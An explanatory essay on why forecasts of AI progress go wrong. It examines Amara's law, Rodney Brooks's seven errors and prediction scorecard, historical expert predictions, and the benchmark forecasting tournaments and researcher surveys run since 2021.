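# Why people misjudge the pace of AI progress

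## What does it mean to misjudge the pace of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as translating a letter, labelling a photograph or writing a program. Researchers, companies and journalists have predicted its progress since the 1950s, often wrongly. Enthusiasts expected too much in the 1960s and again in the 1980s. Since about 2021, many forecasters have expected too little, at least when predicting AI systems' test scores. Most current arguments about pace concern the *large language model* (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs are the basis of today's chatbots and of the "agents" that carry out longer jobs on a computer.

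Two people can look at the same year, disagree about whether AI is moving faster or slower than expected, and both be right, usually because they are talking about different things.

### Four things a prediction can be about

*Capability* is what an AI system can do under test conditions. Researchers mostly measure it with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare systems. *Performance at work* is what a system reliably achieves on real tasks in ordinary use, where instructions are vague and mistakes have consequences. *Adoption* is how many people or organisations use a system, and how much they use it. *Economic effect* is the measurable change in output, prices, jobs or wages that this use causes.

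The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a similar distinction in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026). He estimates that research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, and that a technology needs more than fifty years of large-scale use before it reshapes an economy. Hype, his other time scale, moves fastest. Advertisements for AI agents went from absent to almost unavoidable on San Francisco's buses in about a year. The durations are rules of thumb drawn from a handful of cases and are open to dispute, but his complaint that people hear news about one time scale and make predictions about another doesn't depend on the exact figures.

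Software shows how a single forecast can err in both directions. Imagine someone who predicted in 2021 that AI would soon triple the speed of writing code, and that the software industry would therefore need only a third of its programming hours. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Suppose the tools turn out far better than that, and speed up code-writing tenfold in tests. Suppose also that writing code fills 30% of a programmer's week, with the rest going to meetings, reviews and working out what the customer wants, and that half of all programmers use the tools. Across the profession the saving is then

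0.3 × (1 − 1/10) × 0.5 = 0.135,

or 13.5% of working hours. The forecaster had said 67%. So the forecast was too low on capability by a factor of more than three, and too high on economic effect by a factor of about five. Even an infinitely fast tool would save only 15%, because the limits in this example come from the rest of the job and from the people who don't use it.

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. According to Willison, a software developer who writes about LLMs, 16 experienced programmers worked on tasks from their own open-source projects. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, according to *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Experts in economics had predicted that AI would reduce the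 time by 39%, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

That is a large error about performance at work, but it covers only one type of worker using tools from a single six-month period. It is weak evidence of whether the same experts would have misjudged a benchmark score, and it doesn't settle how AI affects programmers in general. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) report a trial with 96 Google engineers in which AI significantly shortened the time spent on a complex company task. They warn against assuming that the result would hold for other tools or later dates.

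Meanwhile, developers became less willing to work without AI. METR (2026) began a follow-up experiment in August 2025 and reported in February that the data were unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers declined to take part for this reason. METR thinks this probably makes its estimate of the speedup too low. A survey that METR (2026) published in May suggests that there is also a gap between gains in speed and gains in value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported change in the *value* of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. There is reason to doubt these self-reports, since the developers in the 2025 trial mistakenly believed that AI had sped them up by 20%. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers on value of any subgroup, possibly because they had that result in mind.

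### Wrong date, wrong level, bad calibration

Having settled what a forecast is about, one still has to ask in what way it missed.

The most familiar way to misjudge the pace of AI is to get a date wrong. In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an interview, Brooks recalls that many estimates had driverless cars arriving in 2018, 2019 or 2020. His own dated predictions, published on January 1, 2018, mostly take the form "no earlier than", so those are wrong only if something happens sooner than he said. For example, he predicted that driverless taxi services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and he will be right if that happens in 2029 or never happens.

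The date when a technology arrives also depends on what counts as arrival. The taxi company Waymo runs cars with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff can send them instructions when they get stuck. Brooks regards this as a watered-down version of what everyone was promising, and has added a category of "hemming and hawing" to his scorecard for such cases. A less sceptical judge would say that driverless taxis have arrived.

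An estimate gets the level wrong when it misses the amount at a given time, as the experts' 38% and 39% did. People can get the level wrong but the order right. The developers in METR's trial also made decent estimates of how long each task would take them. The correlation between estimated and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, 0 none). They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about whether AI was helping.

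A critic can measure a forecast's error by date or by level, and can make the same forecast look nearly right or hopeless by choosing which to report. If a quantity doubles every six months, a forecast that is off by one year in date is off by a factor of four in level. If a quantity grows by 3% a year, as a healthy economy might, a forecast that is off by a factor of two in level is off by more than 23 years in date.

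*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If someone is well calibrated, the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A single forecast can't show whether someone is well calibrated. Someone who gave an AI system a 10% chance of passing an exam by 2025 may look foolish if it passed, but one in ten such events should happen. If nine out of twenty events given a 10% chance happened, that would be strong evidence of poor calibration. Even then, AI forecasts call for some caution, because a single unexpectedly strong model can make ten predictions fail at once, which is closer to one mistake than to ten. Good calibration also doesn't make a forecast useful. If 30% of the questions in a set turn out "yes", a person who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones will be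 "yes".

Surveys usually report a *median forecast*, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. If five people expect a milestone in 2027, 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2100, the median is 2040. It stays at 2040 even if the last person changes 2100 to 2500. Organisers like medians because extreme answers have little effect on them, but for the same reason a median can hide wide disagreement. A survey's median is easy to confuse with a single person's median date, which is the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

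Some surveys also recruit *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. That record is evidence of skill at tournament questions, which are typically about politics or economics and cover months rather than decades. Their AI forecasts should be checked against results to see whether the skill carries over.

### Amara's law

The best-known generalisation about technological forecasts is *Amara's law*, which states that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation. Nobody seems to know when he first made the remark. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* dates it to 1978, while Farnam Street says he made it to colleagues in the 1960s. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, told the writer Matt Ridley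 that it probably first appeared in a report from the 1960s "or maybe the 1970s". Saffo also said that Amara considered it more an observation than a law and was uncomfortable with having his name on it.

In 1965, the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider wrote in *Libraries of the Future* that people overestimate what one year can bring and underestimate what five or ten can. The idea was already in circulation, since he called it a "modern maxim" (quoted in Futility Closet).

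Licklider's version has numbers in it and Amara's does not, and the numbers affect which forecasts fit the maxim. In 1996 Bill Gates put the short run at two years and the long run at ten, according to WIST (2023), a collection of quotations. Ridley thinks people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years, too little over the first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. Licklider and Gates count from the day of the forecast, while Ridley counts from the invention. A five-year forecast about LLMs that turned out too low is just what Licklider's version predicts. Gates's version doesn't cover five years. By Ridley's, the forecast is a counterexample if one starts counting when chatbots became popular in late 2022.

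The word "effect" could also mean any of the four quantities. The favourite illustration of the law is the satellite navigation system GPS, whose history Brooks (2017) recounts. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 in order to place bombs precisely, nearly cancelled the programme several times, first used it in combat in 1991 and did not generally accept its usefulness until the early 2000s. Today GPS keeps electrical grids synchronised and lets a runner's watch show which side of the street she is on. But this example switches quantities, from the early disappointment over bombing to the later surprise at civilian uses that hardly anyone had forecast, so it is a poor test of whether forecasts of one thing start too high and end too low.

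Digitopoly's 2026 column *Amara's Law* attributes the pattern to two oversights. In the short run, technologists overlook friction, such as purchasing departments, training, incompatible systems and staff who like their routines. In the long run, they overlook how many small adaptations by many firms add up. In one of the column's examples, a company selling image recognition to dentists succeeded after it learned that they wanted coloured overlays on X-rays to show to reluctant patients. This seems right as an explanation of adoption and economic effects. But a new model's benchmark results don't depend on purchasing departments, so if friction is why people overestimate the short run, there is no particular reason to expect short-run forecasts of capability to be too high.

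The law can be tested only if someone specifies the quantity, how long the short run lasts and when it begins. Otherwise, a defender can count every forecast that was too high as short-run overestimation and every forecast that was too low as long-run underestimation. There is also a selection problem, because people retell the law about technologies that eventually succeeded and seldom about Hyperloop, the scheme for sending passengers through tubes at high speed, whose companies have all closed.

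### Brooks's seven errors

Amara's law describes a pattern but explains little about how forecasters think. Brooks tried to explain their thinking in his September 2017 essay "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI", and MIT Technology Review published a shorter version the next month as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. Brooks had directed the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. He was reacting to a news story that claimed robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years. The story projected that the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States would fall from a million to 50,000, though by his count no robots were doing that work at the time.

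His seven errors are these:

1. *Over- and underestimating*: people fall into the pattern of Amara's law, and the open question for AI is how long the long run will be.
2. *Imagining magic*: a technology far enough beyond the present has no known limits, so people credit it with any power they like and nobody can refute them.
3. *Performance versus competence*: people see a machine do one task and assume it has the wider abilities of a person who can do that task.
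4. *Suitcase words*: words such as "learn" and "understand" pack in many meanings, and a narrow machine result borrows all of them.
5. *Exponentials*: people assume that a quantity which has been doubling will go on doubling.
6. *Hollywood scenarios*: people picture one startling new machine arriving in a world that has otherwise stayed the same.
7. *Speed of deployment*: people assume that a working system will spread as quickly as an update to a website.

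Later evidence can test some of these much better than others. The seventh is the easiest to test, since anyone can count vehicles and users. Brooks suggested that driverless cars might need four, five or six decades from a 1987 motorway demonstration in Germany to reach real deployment, which means some time between 2027 and 2047. The fifth can also be tested, now that there are nine more years of data. There he made the risky claim that the success of deep learning, the technique behind LLMs, was "an isolated event", and that no law predicts when another might follow.

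The third and fourth errors concern what people infer, so testing them calls for experiments. A researcher can show people a machine's success, or change the word that describes it, and ask what else they expect the machine to do. The first error can be tested using the conditions already given.

"Imagining magic" and "Hollywood scenarios" are harder cases because both are faults in arguments about machines that nobody had built, and a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Perhaps we can only ask whether people who know how the systems work predict them better than people to whom the systems look like magic.

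The list is also one-sided, because everything on it except half of Amara's law explains why people expect too much too soon. Brooks may have expected too little himself. As evidence that self-improving AI was remote, he wrote that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That was probably fair in 2017, but less than nine years later METR could not run a clean experiment because so many developers refused to work without AI. His scepticism that AI will do AI research better than people may hold up for longer. But the gap he cited closed within a decade, and none of the six errors besides Amara's law would have prepared a reader for that.

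## How did predictions made before 2020 turn out?

The best-known early predictions about AI were too optimistic, often by decades. But they are a small and unusual sample of what people thought at the time, and people have exaggerated some of them in retelling.

### The founders' forecasts

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They wrote that ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. The proposal was optimistic, but it gave no date for machine intelligence, though people sometimes cite it as a forecast that AI would take one summer. In 2006 McCarthy said that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because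 AI was harder than they had thought, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who read many of the original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Simon made the predictions in a 1957 talk, which the two published in 1958. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so chess took about four times as long as they predicted. The music prediction is harder to judge because the answer depends on which critics one asks.

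Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. It failed on either date. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep many jobs, including work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services, because of comparative advantage (machines are best used where their lead over people is largest). Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. That reading seems generous, since comparative advantage can leave work for people even if machines are better at everything. The passage combines an extreme forecast about capability with a much milder one about jobs.

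Newspapers went further than the researchers. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network (a system of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that adjusts itself from examples). The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. The reporters had watched a computer learn to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks of this kind had serious limits, and funding soon fell to almost nothing. Yet today's neural networks, including LLMs, are still built from units that researchers had developed by 1960, as Brooks (2026) points out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. The enthusiasts had picked a good technology but expected it to talk and write half a century too early.

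The most quoted prediction may have been fabricated. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The same article claimed that a robot called Shakey could roam the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, so if *Life* misquoted him, it exaggerated a view that was already very optimistic.

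The mathematician I.J. Good kept revising his predictions. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines that design better machines would drive an "explosive development in science" in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. The predicted events differ a little, but the wait he expected grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 years in 1970.

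These men were probably not typical. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field about when computers would reach adult human intelligence. In Muehlhauser's summary, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Nearly three-quarters therefore expected it to take at least 20 years, so the lack of human-level AI in 1992 did not prove them wrong. Muehlhauser adds that most early AI publications don't forecast how fast the field would move towards human-level AI, perhaps because sceptics had less reason to write about it.

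Some sceptics spoke up. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer from the 1950s, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. Shannon, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, correctly predicted in 1963 that brain-like networks would produce little that was spectacular in the next decade or two, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Muehlhauser thinks that anyone who had spent more than 40 hours studying the field would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. But he did his own reading knowing how the next fifty years went, and he admits he can't be sure.

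### The expert-systems boom

The AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that apply rules, usually collected from human specialists, to a narrow task. The first commercial success, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. By 1988, DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Many of its companies then failed, and Japan's "Fifth Generation" project, a ten-year plan announced in 1981 to build intelligent computers, ended without producing them.

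Investors in the 1980s expected too much, but few experts were publicly predicting human-level AI. Only three of the forecasts Muehlhauser examined date from between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolate computer power and have little to do with expert systems. Researchers themselves coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, when the moderator of a panel of senior scientists warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster. Expert systems worked within limits, and some paid for themselves. The error was about their adoption and economic effect, so it is misleading to treat the 1980s as a repeat of the founders' mistake.

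### Chess and Go

Simon was thirty years too early about chess. Several later forecasts about board games erred in the other direction.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist, 1979 | A program that can beat anyone at chess will have general intelligence and won't play only chess | Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess, beat the world champion in 1997 |
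| Garry Kasparov, world chess champion, 1988 | No computer will beat a grandmaster before 2000 | Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later in 1988 |
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go player, 1997 | Computers may need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of a leading Go program, 2014 | Perhaps ten years until a computer beats the best Go players | Less than two years |

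Kasparov knew more about chess than almost anyone alive, and Coulom built Go programs, so ignorance doesn't explain these wrong predictions. Coulom did hedge, and his "maybe ten years" was much closer than Hut's century. A breakthrough that combines methods in a new way can surprise the people who know the old methods best.

Hofstadter's mistake and the founders' optimism both rested on the assumption that great chess playing and general intelligence went together. Some of the founders believed that discovering the essence of great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human thought, so they saw progress in chess as progress towards general intelligence. Hofstadter thought general intelligence was a long way off, so he concluded that unbeatable chess must be too. Deep Blue played chess by searching around 200 million positions a second, and it had no abilities outside chess.

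Sceptics about computers' progress in games were sometimes right. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. People remember the four predictions in the table because they failed, so the table shows that pessimism existed, including among experts, but not how common it was.

### A collection of 95 predictions

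A better method is to gather predictions whether or not they are famous. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature, and they found 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) counted 95 of these as predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and turned each into a single date, their estimate of the predictor's median.

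The most common forecast, whenever it was made, was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later. One cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody will hold the predictor to it. However, an honest forecaster might also keep saying "twenty years". Suppose AI has a 50% chance of arriving in any twenty-year period, regardless of how long people have already waited. Then twenty years is the correct median every year until it arrives. The chance that AI still hasn't arrived after forty years is one in four, and after sixty years it is one in eight. The long wait since the 1950s is therefore evidence against such a forecaster, but weaker evidence than it appears from a list of a few dozen failed dates.

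Armstrong and Sotala (2012) claimed that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet. The public dataset doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts. The column they had read that way was one of eight recording how each person had arrived at the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction. They had therefore never compared the two groups, and the correction doesn't show that experts predict better. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, drew on the same dataset and called expert judgment about AI timelines poor, so that verdict needs the same caution. Their close studies of five famous cases, including Dartmouth, don't depend on the spreadsheet.

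The data had other problems. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, presents a corrected version with 65 predictions instead of 95. The average date moved from 2040 to 2046, while the median stayed at 2030. AI Impacts did not recheck the paper's findings against the corrected data.

Muehlhauser then looked at who made the 65 forecasts. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a tight-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (He gives the remainder as 29, which must be a slip for 19.) One of the 1990s futurists had co-founded MIRI, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created, so many of the forecasts came from people close to those who did the search. Muehlhauser suspects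 that a search by people from the machine-learning community might have found quite different forecasts.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an AI Impacts count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI as of 2018, so the 65 in this sample are about 5% of the total. The clustering at 15 to 25 years may well be real, but with this sample it could partly reflect what one social circle believed, especially since so many of the forecasts date from the same two years.

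### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks chose his own questions, but he published them all on one day, January 1, 2018, and has returned to them every year since. They cover self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. Some predictions have a "no earlier than" date, some have a "by" date, and some have both, which gives a window. Others say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

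In *predictions scorecard*, Brooks (2019) said he would count a prediction as too pessimistic if the event came before its "no earlier than" date, and too optimistic if its "by" date passed without the event. He added that he might eventually mark down "no earlier than" predictions that stayed unfulfilled for years.

In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up pretty well, though he had been a little too optimistic overall. He had given 2025 as the date for widely available conversational agents that remember long-term context and don't fall into recognisable patterns, and he now counts that as a miss. In July, he graded seven more predictions, dated 2026 to 2028, before those dates had fully passed (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). Most came out in his favour, but he had been too optimistic in expecting suborbital tourist flights more than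 once a week by 2026. That left 19 predictions open, none dated before 2030.

Brooks says he partly foresaw LLMs. In 2018 he predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers on it. ChatGPT became a sensation in 2023, and the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, had appeared in June 2017. He admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea the big thing would be LLMs. At the start of 2023, with ChatGPT already in the news, he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

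A stricter judge might not count this prediction as correct, because Brooks predicted something *beyond* deep learning, and LLMs are deep learning. On that reading, he got the date right, but the advance came from the technology he expected people to move on from.

Brooks does not always mark his predictions in his own favour. Some chatbots now keep notes from earlier conversations, so a lenient judge could say that the conversational agent has at least half arrived, but Brooks marks it as a failure. This strictness lowers his score, but it also supports his broader view that AI progress is slower than people think, so it does little to guard against bias, and an independent judge would be better.

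The form of the predictions matters more than who marks them. Of the 43 rows in his tables, 33 say only that something won't happen before a certain date. Under his main rules, such a prediction can't be marked too optimistic, however long the event takes. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He scores the prediction as correct and also calls it "probably wildly optimistic". Both descriptions are fair, because the prediction only ruled out earlier dates, but anyone who had planned a factory using 2027 as an estimate would have lost a lot of money.

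"No earlier than" predictions can still be informative when other people are confidently promising something sooner. Brooks collected 20 predictions about self-driving cars by industry executives, and by his account all 18 that had come due by the end of 2025 had failed. His own cautious predictions were clearly better. But it is fairly easy to outpredict executives promoting their own products, and doing so doesn't show how well he could predict when things will happen.

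Whether one of Brooks's predictions has failed depends on the definition of "driverless". He predicted that no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would operate in a major US city before 2032. In January 2025 he noted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years early, but he didn't count it because remote staff help the cars. In the same update, Brooks (2025) introduced his "hemming and hawing" category. His objection was consistent with his 2019 statement that "driverless" ruled out a person operating the car remotely, but it is debatable whether giving a stuck car advice counts as operating it.

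In July 2026, however, he relaxed the definition for his prediction about 50 cities so that services like Waymo's would count, saying the world had changed since he made the prediction. He still didn't expect them to reach 50 cities before 2028. So he uses the strict definition where the loose one would make him wrong, and the loose one where he expects to be right under either. He is open about both choices, and readers can regrade the items themselves. The original post is the safer source for this, because the 2026 tables give the date for the first restricted driverless taxi service as 2021 instead of 2022, apparently through a copying error.

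A scorecard also covers only the predictions its author made. Brooks says he failed to foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times after eight years and 582 times after sixteen, but his tables don't include this miss. The tables leave out his looser remarks too. In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter might be "just around the corner", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Two years later he wrote that popular hype about AI was at its peak.

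### Why old forecasts look so optimistic

Most of the famous failed predictions are about human-level AI, which has not arrived, or at least not in a form that people agree counts. Until it does, the only dated forecasts of it that can have failed are those that were too early. Suppose it arrives in 2040, and that five people had predicted 2020 and five had predicted 2060. Their errors would balance exactly, but anyone checking in 2026 would find five failed predictions, all of them too early. The median date in AI Impacts' corrected collection of predictions is 2030, so at least half of them have not yet come due.

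Brooks's tables are skewed the other way, since a prediction that gives only a "no earlier than" date can be wrong only by being too pessimistic. Neither record can measure a general bias, because each counts mainly one kind of error. Predictions about chess and Go can be checked for both kinds, because machines have now beaten the best players at both games. The known errors there run in both directions, although those examples weren't chosen at random.

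The founders Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy also knew one another, worked on similar programs and were encouraged by the same early results, so their failed forecasts are not four independent tests of human judgment. They show that leading experts can be confident and wrong by decades. That is a good reason to distrust anyone's confident date, but a much weaker reason to add twenty years to today's forecasts. Testing whether forecasters tend to predict too early or too late requires many people to answer a list of questions with deadlines before anyone knows the results.

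## Have forecasts since 2021 been too high or too low?

Since 2021, several groups have asked many people the same questions about AI progress by specific dates, then checked the answers. Forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low, sometimes by a wide margin, though some forecasters did much better after a big surprise showed them how fast scores could rise. There are fewer results for other quantities, and those forecasts have been both too high and too low.

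### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of images altered to fool the system. Between 60 and 70 forecasters estimated the best score any AI system would achieve by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

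The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, almost what they expected for 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the best system scored 67.5%. Both results fell outside the ranges the forecasters had considered 90% likely. Their forecasts were slightly low for video (73.0% predicted, 75.3% actual) and slightly high for the altered images (70.4% predicted, 66.6% actual).

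The prize money came to only about $80 per person for each benchmark, so perhaps the forecasters didn't try very hard. But Steinhardt also paid around $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record. Samotsvety thought there was only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% in 2026, four years after that score was actually reached.

The MATH error still looks worse than it was, because its size depends on a single day. The forecasts came due on June 30, 2022, the day Google's Minerva model appeared with a score of 50.3%. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited until July 1, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high by nearly a factor of two instead of too low by a factor of four. The forecasters had expected a gradual climb and failed to foresee that the score would hardly move for most of a year and then jump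 by 43 points.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored a second round of forecasts, this time including his own, made in the summer of 2022 after Minerva's release. His forecast was slightly too high for MATH, where the best score on June 30, 2023 was 69.6% (his 41st percentile), and slightly too low for MMLU, where it was 86.4% (his 66th percentile). The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did a little better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, with a median forecast of 72.5% in July 2022.

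Steinhardt had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had just been lucky. He had listed most of the improvements that raised the MATH score. He had forgotten that newer models would train on more data, and that a new model could be worse in some respects, in this case because its developers had given it less training specifically in mathematics. He estimates that the extra data added about two points and the reduced mathematical training removed about one, so omitting them hardly affected the total.

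Two benchmarks are a very small sample, but the second round suggests that people can forecast scores reasonably well in the year after a jump, which is a different skill from predicting the jump.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, all superforecasters or experts, and 172 questions on subjects such as AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. It had four stages and rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while later accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The later figures are probably right, since the institute used them when it announced the accuracy results.

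By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
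| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Unlikely things do happen, so one has to ask how surprising all four are together. If the four results had nothing to do with one another, the superforecasters' numbers would imply a joint chance of

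0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000. The experts' numbers would imply about 1 in 500. In fact the results are closely related, since a model that is better at one test is usually better at the others. But however closely they move together, the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. So the superforecasters, as a group, were either seriously wrong or quite unlucky. The experts' record is easier to excuse.

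Some of the superforecasters' first answers became outdated almost immediately. In the opening stage, their 95th-percentile forecast for the 2024 score on the MATH benchmark was 55% because, as Steinhardt points out, they had failed to predict Minerva. The actual score passed 55% a year early.

The same tournament's forecasts of climate technology were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. A general reluctance to believe in new technology is therefore unlikely to explain why the AI forecasts were too low.

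Across the 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Predicting no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Sempere (2023) warned in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that forecasters can learn to expect slow change because it scores well over short periods, without knowing where the habit comes from. That would fit the superforecasters' low probabilities, although it's a guess about their thinking.

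According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected spending on training AI to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year and experts expected 5.7% to 19.5%, while the research group Epoch AI used 34% to 91.4%. Few AI specialists answered these questions, so the expert figures include many people from other fields. But anyone who expected spending to grow only slightly each year had a reason to expect only slightly better scores.

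*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither of the two camps had materially changed the other's views on threats to humanity. The 38 results can't settle the dispute either, because people's accuracy on them barely correlated with their views of the long-term risks.

### What AI researchers expect

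AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the second of which had 2,778 respondents. The latest round came out in September 2026, but its 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report by Portfolio. The response rate was about 10%. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

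Respondents gave dates for two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* means that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which each milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, according to the combined forecast.

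| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In every survey, the predicted date for machines being able to do every occupation is at least half a century later than the date for every task. It should be no later, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

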